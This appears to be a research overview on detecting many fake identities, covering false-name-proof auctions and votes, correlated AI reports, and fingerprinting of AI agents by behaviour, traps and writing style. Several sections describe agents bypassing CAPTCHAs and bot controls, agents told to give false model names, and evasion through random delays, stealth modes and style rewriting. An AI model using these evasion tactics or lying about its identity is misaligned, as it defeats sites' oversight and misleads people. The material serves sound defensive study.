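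For other goods, one safe method is to sell everything as a single bundle, with the highest bidder paying the second-highest bid. A second name doesn't help, because it would also have to bid for the whole bundle. But in the first case above, the rival would get both stalls, worth 8 to them, even though two other people valued the stalls at 10 in total. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) presents an auction that resists false names and produced more total value in simulations than selling a single bundle, though it can't guarantee the highest total.

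### Votes

Voting rules without payments have to give up much more. Majority rule rewards extra votes. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies every rule that treats the options alike, never rewards a voter for casting extra votes and never makes a voter regret taking part. With some fixed probability, each of these rules ignores the votes and picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and checks whether all the votes rank the same one higher. If they do, that option wins. If not, a coin flip decides between the two.

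For a yes-or-no question, the most responsive of these rules follows a unanimous vote and flips a coin in all other cases. If 999 people vote yes and one votes no, the town flips a coin. A campaigner's 300 copies then have no more power than a single vote, because one dissenting vote is enough to force the coin flip and more votes have no further effect. Unfortunately, 300 honest residents who agree with each other also have no more power than a single voter.

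Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, found a way around this if extra votes cost something. Let *c* be the cost of an extra vote as a share of what winning is worth to the voter. When both options have at least one vote, under their rule the leading option wins with probability ½ + *c* × (its lead), up to 1. Each extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most *c*, so it is never worth more than it costs. If *c* is 0.15, a lead of one vote gives a 65% chance of winning, a lead of two gives 80%, and a lead of four or more guarantees a win.

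The rule uses chance only when the lead is smaller than 1/(2*c*). A lead that small is unlikely in a large electorate, and Wagman and Conitzer proved that the probability of choosing the majority's option approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. No other false-name-proof rule of this kind follows the majority more closely.

The cheaper the copies are, the larger the electorate must be. Suppose closing the street is worth $10,000 to the campaigner and an extra account costs $5, so that *c* is 0.0005. An option then needs a lead of 1,000 votes to be sure of winning. In the town's poll, the reported result of 600 to 400 would give yes only a 60% chance. In a city where 100,000 people split 52% to 48%, the majority would have a lead of 4,000 and be sure to win. But if accounts cost five cents each, the required lead would rise to 100,000, and the city's majority would have little more than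 a 50% chance. The town also has to set *c* for whoever has the most to gain, and it probably doesn't know who that is.

The good result disappears if supporters can share the cost. Suppose a vote is tied at two each, *c* is again 0.15, and both supporters of one option cast an extra vote. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, so each supporter pays 0.15 and gains 0.30. Wagman and Conitzer worked out the best rule that also resists such groups. When *c* is 0.1 and between a third and two thirds of voters favour one option, even that rule picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time as the electorate grows. Campaigns normally pool their supporters' money, so shared costs are the more realistic case.

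### Reports as evidence

Reviews and forecasts can inform a reader even if nobody counts them as votes. If 32 reports all say that a firm will default, the reader wants to know how much the last 31 add to the first. Bara calls a new report Z an epistemic Sybil if I(Θ;Z|R) = 0, where Θ is the unknown fact and R is the set of reports the reader already has. The expression measures how much Z reduces uncertainty about Θ for someone who already knows R. If it is zero, Z is worthless to that reader, no matter who wrote it or how original it sounds.

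He needs only two reports to prove that a reader cannot tell from the reports alone whether they are independent. Suppose the firm is equally likely to default or survive, each report is right 70% of the time, and both predict default. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability of default is 70%. If the two are independent, it is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84.5%. A reader who sees only the reports has to give the same probability in both cases, so it will be at least 7 percentage points off in one of them.

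To test how much this matters, Bara made more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short memos about the revenue of fictional companies, so it could not know the answers from its training. Each memo gave one of three parts of the revenue directly and the other two through a percentage and a growth rate, and the model had to work out the total. The memos also contained some error. Bara then combined the estimates as if they were independent and calculated a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time.

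The range contained the truth 94.0% of the time with one report per company, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports drawn from the same memo. The range had narrowed as if the reports came from 32 separate sources, but the estimates were hardly more accurate. Using many reports did little harm when each came from a different memo. The range contained the truth 92.7% of the time with 16 such reports, compared with 40.0% with 16 reports from one memo.

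#### How much are 32 reports worth?

A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent reports that would carry as much information as *n* related ones:

*n* / (1 + ρ(*n* − 1))

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two reports. With *n* = 32 and ρ = 0.7, the formula gives 32/22.7, or about 1.4. More reports would barely help, since the value cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.43.

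The answer depends heavily on ρ. If the only error that Bara's reports share is the one in the memo, his data give a ρ of 0.33, and 32 reports are worth about 2.8 independent ones. But the model also tended to misread the memo in the same way each time, with a correlation of 0.719 between its misreadings. Including this raises ρ to about 0.81, which makes the 32 reports worth about 1.2 independent ones. Agents that run on different models may share errors too, so an operator's choice of models could change ρ.

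The second value fits better. When Bara allowed only for the memo's error, coverage dropped as low as 85.0%. When he also allowed for repeated misreadings, it stayed between 94.0% and 95.3%. He decided to test this correction after seeing the simpler one fail, though he estimated the correlation from separate data. These results come from one small model doing one kind of task, so the numbers may not carry over to product reviews or political comments.

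The formula also assumes every pair of reports is equally correlated. If 16 reports come from each of two unrelated memos, with ρ at 0.7 within each group, the 32 reports are equivalent to about 2.8 independent ones. Treating them all as one group with the same ρ gives 1.4, which discards half the evidence. If all 32 are independent, treating them this way discards more than 95% of it.

The formula also assumes that errors follow a bell curve, and Bara's did so only roughly. About 1.2% were more than three standard deviations from the average, compared with 0.27% in a bell curve. Deliberate lies violate the assumptions altogether, because the formula treats errors as honest noise that is as likely to be too high as too low. The discount still limits the damage. If an operator adds 32 false reports to three honest, independent ones, the discount cuts the false reports' share of the weight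 from 91% to 32%, though that may still be enough to mislead.

#### Who decides which reports belong together?

Any discount requires knowing which reports share a source. One approach is to give a group of near-identical reports no more combined influence than a single report. Bara cites clone-robust weighting, a version by Berriaud and Wattenhofer that works with any consistent measure of the distance between reports. Like all rules of this kind, it also discounts independent witnesses who happen to agree.

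In Bara's test of grouping similar reports, wording mattered far more than the number of real sources. He chose the similarity threshold on separate data to balance wrong merges against wrong separations. The method wrongly merged 62% of pairs that came from different memos but had similar wording, and wrongly separated 85% of pairs that came from the same memo but had different wording. At every threshold, at least one of the two error rates was 84.6% or higher. Bara supplied the wording himself to make the test as hard as possible, so ordinary reports might cause far fewer errors. But an operator who wants 32 copies to look independent could ask a model to reword their reports in the same way.

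The alternative is to record where each report came from. Even an accurate record wouldn't be enough to tell whether reports are independent, because two reports with different listed sources may both depend on a third source that nobody recorded. A report that paraphrases another may also add information, if the model that wrote it corrected a mistake using knowledge from its training.

If independent reports count for more, operators also have a reason to falsify the record by hiding a shared source. Bara leaves open how to design a system that removes this incentive. An operator might also invent 32 separate sources, each with its own documents, and truthfully record which report came from which. Bara says preventing this requires an outside limit on who can create a source, such as hardware that is hard to duplicate or checks by an institution.

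## Can a website recognise the same agent by how it behaves?

A website can often work out which model or agent product is behind a visit from how the visitor connects, clicks and types. In experiments, classifiers picked the right model out of 14 roughly three times in four, and the right product out of six every time. But a site has to know who operates an agent to find copies, and none of these experiments tested that.

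### What a visit leaves behind

When an agent opens the town's poll, the site can see the connection's internet address and the network it belongs to. To set up encryption, the browser sends a message (the TLS Client Hello) listing the methods it supports, and the list and its order vary with the software. Each page request also carries HTTP headers, short lines that give details such as the browser's name and language. A script on the loaded page can then read the screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores, which together make up a browser fingerprint. The same script can log every click, scroll and keypress to the millisecond.

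Some agents send request headers that distinguish them from ordinary browsers. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Whose Agent Are You?* that requests from AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, usually named the Edge browser in one header and a windowless version of Chrome in another. Another framework, Browser Use, sent 89% of its requests with combinations of headers that no real browser produces.

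Other agents have odd habits on the page. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recorded seven agents as they booked flights, shopped and posted on a forum. ChatGPT Agent pasted text with Ctrl+V even when it reported running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. Skyvern filled in all but the last 20 characters of a long answer at once and typed the rest key by key. All seven agents' pointers jumped straight to the spot they clicked, instead of moving along a path as a person's does.

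The network layers are much less useful when an agent runs inside its owner's browser. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six agents to test sites and found that those running in an ordinary copy of Chrome produced the same TLS greetings as a person using Chrome. Two of the agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, also got past every defence on the test sites when they ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, including a CAPTCHA that blocked most of the other agents.

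### How a classifier learns to tell models apart

Many of these quirks come from the harness. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a site could still recognise the model when every agent used the same harness. They gave 14 models 1,050 tasks each, drawn from two sets of questions to answer on Wikipedia and two sets of products to find on Amazon. The harness, Midscene.js, showed the model a screenshot, carried out the click or keypress it chose, and took another screenshot. A script recorded what happened on the page. The researchers ignored IP addresses and headers, which are easy to fake.

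They turned each session into 41 numbers, or features. Some are counts, such as clicks and pages visited. Many describe timing, including the delay before the first action, the average gap between actions and how much the gaps vary. Others describe where the agent clicked, how far down it scrolled, and what share of its keypresses were Enter, Tab and similar keys.

A classifier learns from sessions whose model is already known. The most accurate one here was XGBoost, a program that builds hundreds of small decision trees. One tree might split sessions by whether the average gap between clicks exceeds six seconds, then split those with longer gaps by whether the agent ever used the back button. Each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. The researchers trained on half of the tasks, used a quarter to choose settings, and tested on the remaining quarter.

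They scored the result with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector with 75% precision and 70% recall has an F1 of about 0.72. With 14 models, the overall score is the average of the models' F1 scores.

#### Results for 14 models

The average F1 over all 14 models was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the task set. The "up to 96%" in the paper's abstract is the score of one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. The lowest score was 0.45, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on one of the shopping sets, which is still well above the score of about 0.07 that guessing would give.

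The averages hold only for conditions like those in training:

| Trained on | Tested on | Average F1 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| one task set | the same task set | 0.73–0.79 | 0.07 |
| one task set | the other task set on the same site | 0.41–0.56 | 0.07 |
| both task sets on one site | each of those task sets | 0.71–0.81 | 0.07 |
| one site | the other site | 0.26–0.30 | 0.07 |
| one harness | the same harness | 0.80–0.83 | 0.17 |
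| one harness | the other harness | 0.10–0.21 | 0.17 |
| both harnesses | each of those harnesses | 0.74–0.81 | 0.17 |

The last three rows come from a smaller test with six models, in which Browser Use was the other harness. A classifier trained on only one harness did no better than guessing on the other. Training on both restored most of the accuracy. The classifier therefore recognises a pairing of model and harness, and a site needs examples of every pairing it wants to identify. It can collect them by running the agents itself. Gathering all the sessions for the main experiment took about three days and $2,890 in fees for the commercial models, and fitting the classifier to one task set took about three seconds.

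The most useful features were about timing. A model needs time to read a screenshot and decide what to do, and the length of that pause differs from model to model. The pause could also depend on the computer that runs the model, so the classifier might be recognising the server rather than the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues checked this for three models by switching the software that served them, and F1 was still 0.83 to 0.84. They did not vary the servers' hardware or location.

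Recognition also requires a fairly long visit. Average F1 was 0.27 with only the first 10 events of a session, 0.56 with 50 and 0.72 with 100, close to the 0.75 for complete sessions. The classifier was trained on complete sessions, so one trained on short visits might do better. Still, an agent answering a one-question poll may produce fewer than ten events, far fewer than a shopping site or a long survey would record.

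A classifier may also fail to detect that a session comes from a model outside its training data. The researchers tested this by leaving out one model at a time, scoring detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Most models scored above 0.60, and the best result was 0.84, for GPT-5.4. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data, but it scored as low as 0.38 when it was left out. The classifier tended to misidentify it as one of the models in the training data.

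That weakness matters for finding copies, because a match on a rare setup is the strongest evidence of a shared operator. A site is unlikely to have training examples of a rare setup, so this kind of classifier will probably mislabel its sessions as coming from a more common one.

### Telling agent products apart

Recognising a whole product, including its harness, is easier. Kang and colleagues tested AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern and the computer-using agents of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Each visited the same test site 30 times. A classifier identified the right visitor in 86% of sessions from request timing alone, 82% from headers and 77% from TLS details. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents looked nearly identical on the network, and the classifier never correctly identified Gemini's from TLS details or headers. Behaviour on the page distinguished all six agents from one another and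 from 30 people with 100% accuracy.

This score is perfect, but the test was small and included only agents the classifier had been trained on. Each agent made 30 visits, and 30 successes in a row are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%.

The site's design also helped the classifier. All the agents were told to visit the same seven pages in order. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last page in every run, while AutoGen and Browser Use did not, and the classifier's features included which pages each visitor had opened. Some of what it learned may therefore apply only to this site. The 30 people all used one researcher's laptop, to keep their own addresses out of the logs, so the network features for people describe a single computer.

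*FP-Agent* was a larger experiment, with 1,000 sessions from each of seven agents and 546 sessions from 56 students. Features of typing, scrolling and mouse movement gave an average F1 of 0.999 when the training and test sessions came from the same three tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained on two tasks and tested on the third, F1 fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser fingerprints raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97.

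I would be wary of treating that recovery as evidence that agents can be recognised in general, because the browser fingerprints mostly reflected the machines the agents ran on. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude had identical fingerprints on the same Mac. The agents used the same machines for all three tasks, so the classifier may partly have been recognising machines from its training data, which it couldn't do if an agent ran on a customer's laptop.

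Even so, a site that studies behaviour can do much better than common defences. When the researchers turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. The controls stopped only Manus, which is on Cloudflare's list of bots that identify themselves.

### Traps that make an agent reveal itself

The methods above rely only on observation, but a site can also arrange its pages or services so that an agent has to do something revealing. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) did this in *Say Shibboleth* with honeypots, which are decoy servers that attract attackers. The title refers to a biblical story in which people revealed who they were by how they pronounced a word.

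One of their traps was a server that appeared to hold passwords for electrical substations. A visiting agent had to name the model it ran on before it could connect, and the server rejected the placeholders and outdated names that agents commonly give. To get the passwords, the agent then had to write several short work records, which the defenders could compare with samples from known models.

Agents gave their real names surprisingly often, though many also gave false ones. One agent running on Grok 4.6 sent 69 different strings, only one of which was its true name. The researchers identified the right model, out of 15, in 84% to 90% of runs by taking the first valid name that was not on their list of common fakes.

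When they used the written text only where there was no valid name, accuracy was 90% to 92% on the two traps that collected text. The text alone gave between 36% and 54%. This is far better than guessing among 15 models, but it means that the headline figure of about 90% comes mostly from agents stating their own names. (How well writing style works as a fingerprint is a subject of its own.)

#### Recognising the harness

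To identify the harness, Pasquini and colleagues built a trap that depended on how the software handles ordinary work:

- The server leaked three passwords in different formats. Some harnesses hide certain formats from the model for safety, so the password that the agent used, and whether part of it was missing, narrowed down the harness.
- The server left one request unanswered for 150 seconds. Some harnesses give up after a fixed time, and others let the model carry on with something else.
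- The agent had to check several machines. Some harnesses send such checks all at once, others one at a time.

The researchers worked out the rules in advance, mainly from the harnesses' source code. With these rules, they correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs. One of the four, Claude Code, ran with only one model, so its result could partly reflect the model.

An ordinary site could use only some of these methods. It can't make every voter wait two and a half minutes or leak passwords to them. But it could record whether a visitor's requests overlap, which would inconvenience no one.

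#### When agents hide their identity

Pasquini's team then told agents on six models to give a false name whenever they were asked what they were. The agents did so in 92% of runs. Identification by declared name fell from 95% to 8%, while identification from the text fell only from 81% to 77%. The 81% is well above the 54% for all 15 models, so this test, with six models and a single task, was evidently easier.

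The researchers suggest believing a declared name only if the defender has writing samples from that model, and otherwise relying on the text. This raised accuracy against agents that gave false names to 79%. But the researchers had no samples from any of the three models those agents claimed to be. The rule would presumably fail if an operator chose the name of a model the defender had samples from.

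#### Fingerprints from commands

Agents that write code or operate a computer through typed commands leave a different kind of evidence. Pasquini's team describe an earlier system, Trace, that used the commands an attacking agent typed on a honeypot to identify its model family in 98% of sessions. The test covered one scenario and seven models, each from a different family.

*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes LIDAR, a method for identifying the model behind a coding agent. LIDAR gives the agent three pairs of programming tasks and records whether the agent checks its changes, how it recovers from a failure, and what it does when a test contradicts the instructions. With separate reference data for each of three harnesses, LIDAR identified the right model out of 24 in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the harness. When the test included models it had no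 data on, its balanced accuracy fell to about 80%.

LIDAR is meant to let customers check that a provider is supplying the model they pay for. The tester runs the agent on their own computer and sees every command, file change and error. A website sees only what reaches its server or happens on its pages, so LIDAR's accuracy is not a guide to how well a website could recognise the same agent.

### Random delays, fixed procedures and retraining

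If timing identifies a model, an operator could disguise the model by adding random pauses. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried this, and the accuracy of a classifier trained on ordinary sessions dropped sharply as the delays grew. A new classifier trained on delayed sessions recovered most of the lost accuracy. It relied less on the agent's speed and more on where the agent clicked, which keys the agent pressed and how often the agent followed links.

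They also tried to make the models behave alike by telling the agents to start with one short search, look at the results in order, check the requirements on each product page, avoid going back unnecessarily, and stop after choosing. On one set of shopping tasks with four models, the classifier's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.44, where guessing would give 0.25. Retraining it on sessions that followed the procedure raised F1 to 0.96. A classifier trained on an equal mixture of both kinds of session scored 0.89 on sessions with the original instructions and 0.91 on those with the fixed procedure.

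Models can evidently follow the same written procedure and still behave differently. They can interpret "one concise search" differently, click on different parts of a link and pause for different lengths of time. A harness that makes every click and pause uniform in software might remove more of these differences than instructions do, but the researchers did not test one.

Retraining was easy because the researchers knew which model had produced each delayed session. A site lacks this information about its visitors. It can run the models itself and add delays, but it has to guess how an agent's operator adds them. Lugoloobi's team accept that a private or frequently changing procedure could increase the data a site needs.

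Some disguises make an agent easier to spot. Fayolle and colleagues compared Browser Use's stealth mode with its normal cloud service. In normal mode, 2% of its visits came from addresses that a reputation service listed as belonging to hosting companies. In stealth mode, 98% did, and Google's and Cloudflare's checks blocked it after letting the normal version through. Another agent, Crawl4AI, has a stealth mode that changed its headers in ways that also seem to have made it look more suspicious.

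Kang and colleagues did not test evasion. They argue that an operator would have to fake timing, headers, TLS details and behaviour together, since a mismatch between any of them could give the agent away. This is plausible if the agent is trying to pass as a person. The operator's task is easier on a site that allows AI agents, because the copies only need to look like separate customers of a popular product, which they already do if they use that product.

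### One product, many operators

A site that recognises ChatGPT Agent perfectly still can't tell 300 residents who use it from one campaigner running 300 copies. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would classify two agents as one system if their back ends and decision-making were identical, which is normally true of two customers' copies of the same product.

Behaviour can link visits to an individual person. Kang's team cite a study by Crichton and colleagues that covered more than 150,000 people over two years. Browsing habits combined with browser fingerprints re-identified users in a group of 100,000 with an F1 of 0.869. People develop their own habits, whereas agents from the same product behave largely alike even when they work for different customers.

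The experiments on agents could not have shown whether any personal traces remain, because the researchers ran all the agents themselves, which in effect gave every session in an experiment the same operator. A search for studies that link agent sessions by operator, using network, account, payment or memory traces, found proposals but no measurements.

Network addresses are one possible source of such traces, but they can mislead. Fayolle and colleagues found that Browser Use's normal cloud service reached their sites through 35 different networks and Skyvern through 34, because both route traffic through home internet connections. One customer's sessions could therefore look unrelated. ChatGPT Agent always came from a single network, so unrelated customers would appear to share one. An agent running on its owner's computer uses the owner's connection, which is more informative, but people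 in one household or office may share that connection.

The browser fingerprint may help if the copies run on the operator's own machines. Among the students in *FP-Agent*, the most common fingerprint accounted for 12.5% of the human data. If independent participants have it at the same rate, finding that fingerprint on two accounts multiplies the odds of a shared operator by eight. A matching fingerprint is nearly useless for agents that run on the provider's computers. Manus had the same fingerprint in 97% of its sessions. If other Manus customers get the same setup, a match between two Manus accounts raises the odds by only about 3%.

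An operator's instructions could also make an agent's copies recognisable. The fixed-procedure experiment showed that changing the prompt can alter an agent's behaviour enough to confuse a classifier. Copies that follow one campaigner's prompt might therefore behave more like each other than like agents whose owners wrote their own instructions. But many residents may type similar requests, and an operator can ask a model to write 300 different prompts.

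Shared memory might be easier to test for. A site could show each account a different invented detail, such as the name of a side street, and check whether it turns up in another account's comments. This would catch a single instance running several accounts, or copies that share a memory. It would miss copies that run separately, as most of a campaigner's 300 copies probably would.

Account records may be the most promising source, since a payment card or recovery phone number belongs to the customer, not the product. Reid and colleagues propose looking for clusters of fake identities in account data and behaviour, as online marketplaces already do for fake accounts and reviews. They list this as a way to recover after an attack, and would rely first on tying each agent to a verified person or firm.

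To test this directly, researchers could recruit 50 customers of one agent product, have each write their own instructions and run ten accounts, and measure how often a classifier correctly pairs accounts that belong to the same customer. The classifier would be useful against copies only if it could do this when the accounts share the same model, harness and task.

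## Can writing style show that one agent is behind many names?

The writing style of comments, reviews and survey answers often reveals which model wrote them, and sometimes which person did. It is a poor guide to who operates a model, because one operator can make 300 copies write in different styles, and strangers who use the same assistant may sound alike.

### How authorship verification works

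Authorship verification means deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. It rests on the idea of an idiolect, a set of language habits that stays fairly stable from one text to the next. A combination of habits may be unique even though a single habit rarely is. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, gives the example of Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber known as the Unabomber. Twelve words and phrases, including "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably", tied his anonymous manifesto to his other writings.

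A program can compare habits in four steps:

1. Choose the features to measure. Function words such as "the", "and" and "that" are popular because people use them whatever the topic and seldom think about them. Character n-grams, all the runs of *n* characters in a text, also capture spelling, word endings and punctuation. With *n* = 4, "the bus" gives "the ", "he b", "e bu" and " bus".
2. Turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per feature.
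3. Calculate the distance between the vectors.
4. Compare the distance with a threshold, which the program's designers set using texts whose authors they know.

Suppose two accounts each post a 20-word comment on the town's street poll:

- Comment A: "I think that the street should close, and that the buses should go to the north of the old market."
- Comment B: "Close the street and move the buses, and give us trees, benches and a quiet place to sit with friends."

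Both comments support closing the street and mention buses, but their function words differ. The table gives the rate of each function word per 100 words. The "usual spread" is an invented standard deviation, which measures how much the rate varies among comments in general.

| Word | Comment A | Comment B | Gap | Usual spread | Gap ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
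| and | 5 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| that | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 4 |

All three gaps are 10, but the gap for "that" counts double because its rate normally varies less. The average of the last column, (2 + 2 + 4) / 3 or about 2.67, is Burrows's Delta, a standard measure of distance in stylometry. If the threshold is 1.5, the comments count as the work of different people.

That result is unreliable, because replacing a single "that" in comment A would cut the distance to 2. Real comparisons need many more features and much more text. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) used about 2,000 words of known writing and 500 words of disputed writing for each Twitter user, and few people write that much in an online poll.

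Newer methods use a neural network to learn the features. LUAR, one of the most widely used, is trained on many authors' texts to give similar vectors to texts by the same person. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) shuffled the words in each text to check whether LUAR responds to style or only to topic. Its accuracy at naming the author fell from 71% to 20.5%. The accuracy of MiniLM, a general-purpose network, fell only from 38.5% to 36%, so it must have depended mostly on which words appeared rather than on their order.

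### Why models have recognisable habits

Developers first train a language model to continue text of every kind, then train it further to act as a helpful assistant. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, suspected that this second stage narrows the range of styles a model can produce. They gave 16 models the first 500 words of texts by people and compared the models' continuations with the real ones. Most models' continuations differed from the real ones in the same ways, for example by being less conversational and more informational. The researchers attribute these similarities partly to similar training data. But models also have individual stylistic habits, much as people do.

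A classifier can easily learn these habits. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained one to identify whether ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek wrote a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time. Much of the evidence was in word choice, but the patterns persisted even after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised the texts.

Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, tested whether a model remains recognisable when playing a role. He told models from four companies to act as analysts and assess 55 political statements, such as the claim that a $20 minimum wage would reduce poverty without significant job losses. Each model received the same instructions and assessed every statement five times. Two further models, Qwen and Llama, supplied texts for a fifth category called "unknown". A small classifier trained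 on these assessments achieved an average F1 of 0.978 on 24 new statements. In an earlier test, about 440 training texts were enough for an F1 of 0.977. Some habits are plain to see, such as GPT-5.2's repeated use of the phrase "not verifiable as stated", which Dietrich had already noticed.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the four models, could also do the sorting. It scored 0.705 with no examples and 0.996 after seeing 40, though without the "unknown" category.

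Dietrich tested the classifier under favourable conditions. He used a low temperature, which reduces randomness in a model's output, and he acknowledges that a higher one might blur the differences between models. The classifier had also trained on examples of the "unknown" category, so its score is weak evidence of how it would handle an entirely new model. More importantly, he gave several models the same role, so he did not test one model playing several roles, as it would in a campaign.

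### Linking accounts by what they say

People also reveal who they are by mentioning where they work, where they studied or what they like. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues used such details to match accounts automatically. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then tried to find each profile's owner among about 89,000 forum users.

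Their method has four stages: extract, search, reason and calibrate. First, a language model summarises what each person has revealed in their posts or profile. A program then turns the summaries into vectors and finds the 100 forum accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile. Next, a cheap model picks the likeliest of the 100, or none, and a stronger model checks the choice. Finally, the researchers discard matches if the stronger model's stated confidence is below a cut-off, which they set according to how many errors they will accept.

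At 99% precision, the method found 45.1% of the matches. Searching without the reason stage found 4.4%, and an older technique, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

The method did far worse when people revealed less about themselves. In a second test, Lermen and colleagues studied 9,781 Reddit users who had posted both in the site's main film community and in at least one of five smaller ones. They treated each person's posts in the two places as separate accounts and kept only opinions about films. The method linked 2.8% of the pairs at 99% precision, and 8.5% when more errors were allowed, at 90% precision. At the lower precision, the share linked rose from 3.1% among people who had mentioned one film in both places to 48.1% among those who had mentioned ten or more.

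A third test split Reddit users' comments into earlier and later halves at least a year apart, and the method linked the two halves for about a third of the users at 99% precision. These comments could be on any subject, so they could reveal much more about a user than taste in films.

None of this works well on invented personas. A real person has one career and one home town, and mentions them under every name. An operator can give each copy a different job, school and list of favourite films, as Westwood did with the personas of his survey agent. The copies' accounts then share no biographical details for the search stage to find. An operator could also borrow the details of an uninvolved person, who might then look like the owner of the account.

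A careless operator might let a model invent the biographies, and several personas might then all love gouda and mangoes. Other people's personas from that model would too, so a site would do better to look for an unusual shared detail, such as the same mistaken memory of a council meeting.

The method is better at exposing honest people. In a separate experiment, Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent web access and descriptions of 338 Hacker News users, again without names. The agent identified 226 of them correctly and named the wrong person for 25. The search cost $1 to $4 per user. These users had all published their identities, so they were probably easier to find than most. Even so, a town that ran such a search on its poll would be more likely to unmask residents who write under pseudonyms than to link the campaigner's copies.

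### Rewriting and personas

An operator can try to disguise its agent's writing style by having a model rewrite every post. Malik and Awan tested how this kind of rewriting affects the identification of human authors. LUAR identified the right blogger out of 50 for 81.5% of original posts, but for only 15% after a small open model rewrote them to be clearer and more professional. The accuracy of a simpler program that counted words and character n-grams fell from 81% to 42.5%. Asking the rewriting model to preserve the author's voice did little to improve LUAR's accuracy.

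More text did not make up for the rewriting. In a test with 20 bloggers, eight original posts were enough to identify every one of them, but with rewritten posts accuracy levelled off at about 50%. Rewriting barely changed LUAR's accuracy on news articles, which went from 71% to 70%, because each journalist covered a particular subject.

Rewriting hides an author better when it targets the features that reveal them. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) built an agent to decide whether a particular journalist had written an article. It compared features such as sentence length, punctuation and the share of words that appear only once. With 500 of the journalist's articles to learn from, it reached an F1 of 0.827. Ordinary paraphrasing lowered this to 0.762. When the agent explained what had revealed the author and a model rewrote the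 article using that explanation, F1 fell to 0.561, close to guessing.

These experiments compared rewritten text with a person's original writing, but a site looking for copies would have to compare one AI-written text with another. Sun and colleagues found that a model's own habits survive rewriting, so rewriting may hide a person while leaving the model recognisable. That is fairly good for an operator on any site where many others use the same model, because recognising the model would not by itself show which accounts are the operator's.

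#### Giving each copy a voice

Personas can make one model's texts look less alike. *LLMpedia* (2026) compared encyclopedia articles that GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.3-70B each wrote under different political personas. With either model, two articles on the same subject shared only 4% to 17% of their three-word sequences. On the main topics, the section headings overlapped by 2% to 6% for GPT-5-mini but by 77% to 98% for Llama. An operator using Llama would therefore get new wording with nearly the same outline.

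Ideas may also be harder to vary than wording. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors, first with a plain request and then after telling each model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the poet prompt, answers varied in 66% more independent ways, by one measure. The effective number of different ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily have been chance. So 300 copies arguing for closing the street might each write in a different style but still give the same few reasons.

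A persona can also stay in character. In *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?*, Amin and Salminen (2026) built personas from 41,300 posts on Moltbook, had them hold a nine-turn discussion, and matched messages to the right persona 75% of the time. That is useful to an operator, who wants each account to be consistent and distinct from the others.

These are measurements of variety. They don't establish how often a verification program would still link two personas that run on the same model.

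### Imitating someone is harder than looking different

In 2012 Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie and then spent almost three years sending emails to her family and friends in her name. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists who examined the emails could tell that he used them for a different grammatical purpose than she did.

Zeng and Nini, who recount the case, tested whether a language model would do better. They gave GPT-4o samples of a person's writing and had it rewrite someone else's text in that person's style. The samples were emails, text messages and tweets. The prompts ranged from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and versions and voted for the best. They then used six verification methods to compare the results with the person's real writing.

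The methods rejected most of the imitations, and the elaborate prompts worked no better than the simple one. Two methods did slightly worse than they had on real texts by other people, and a third often gave inconclusive scores. But LUAR was better at rejecting imitations than other people's real writing, with a 69% higher rate of correct rejections on emails. This is probably because GPT-4o used too varied a vocabulary, while people repeat their favourite words and phrases. Zeng and Nini suggest that LUAR may have been detecting AI text as well as comparing authors.

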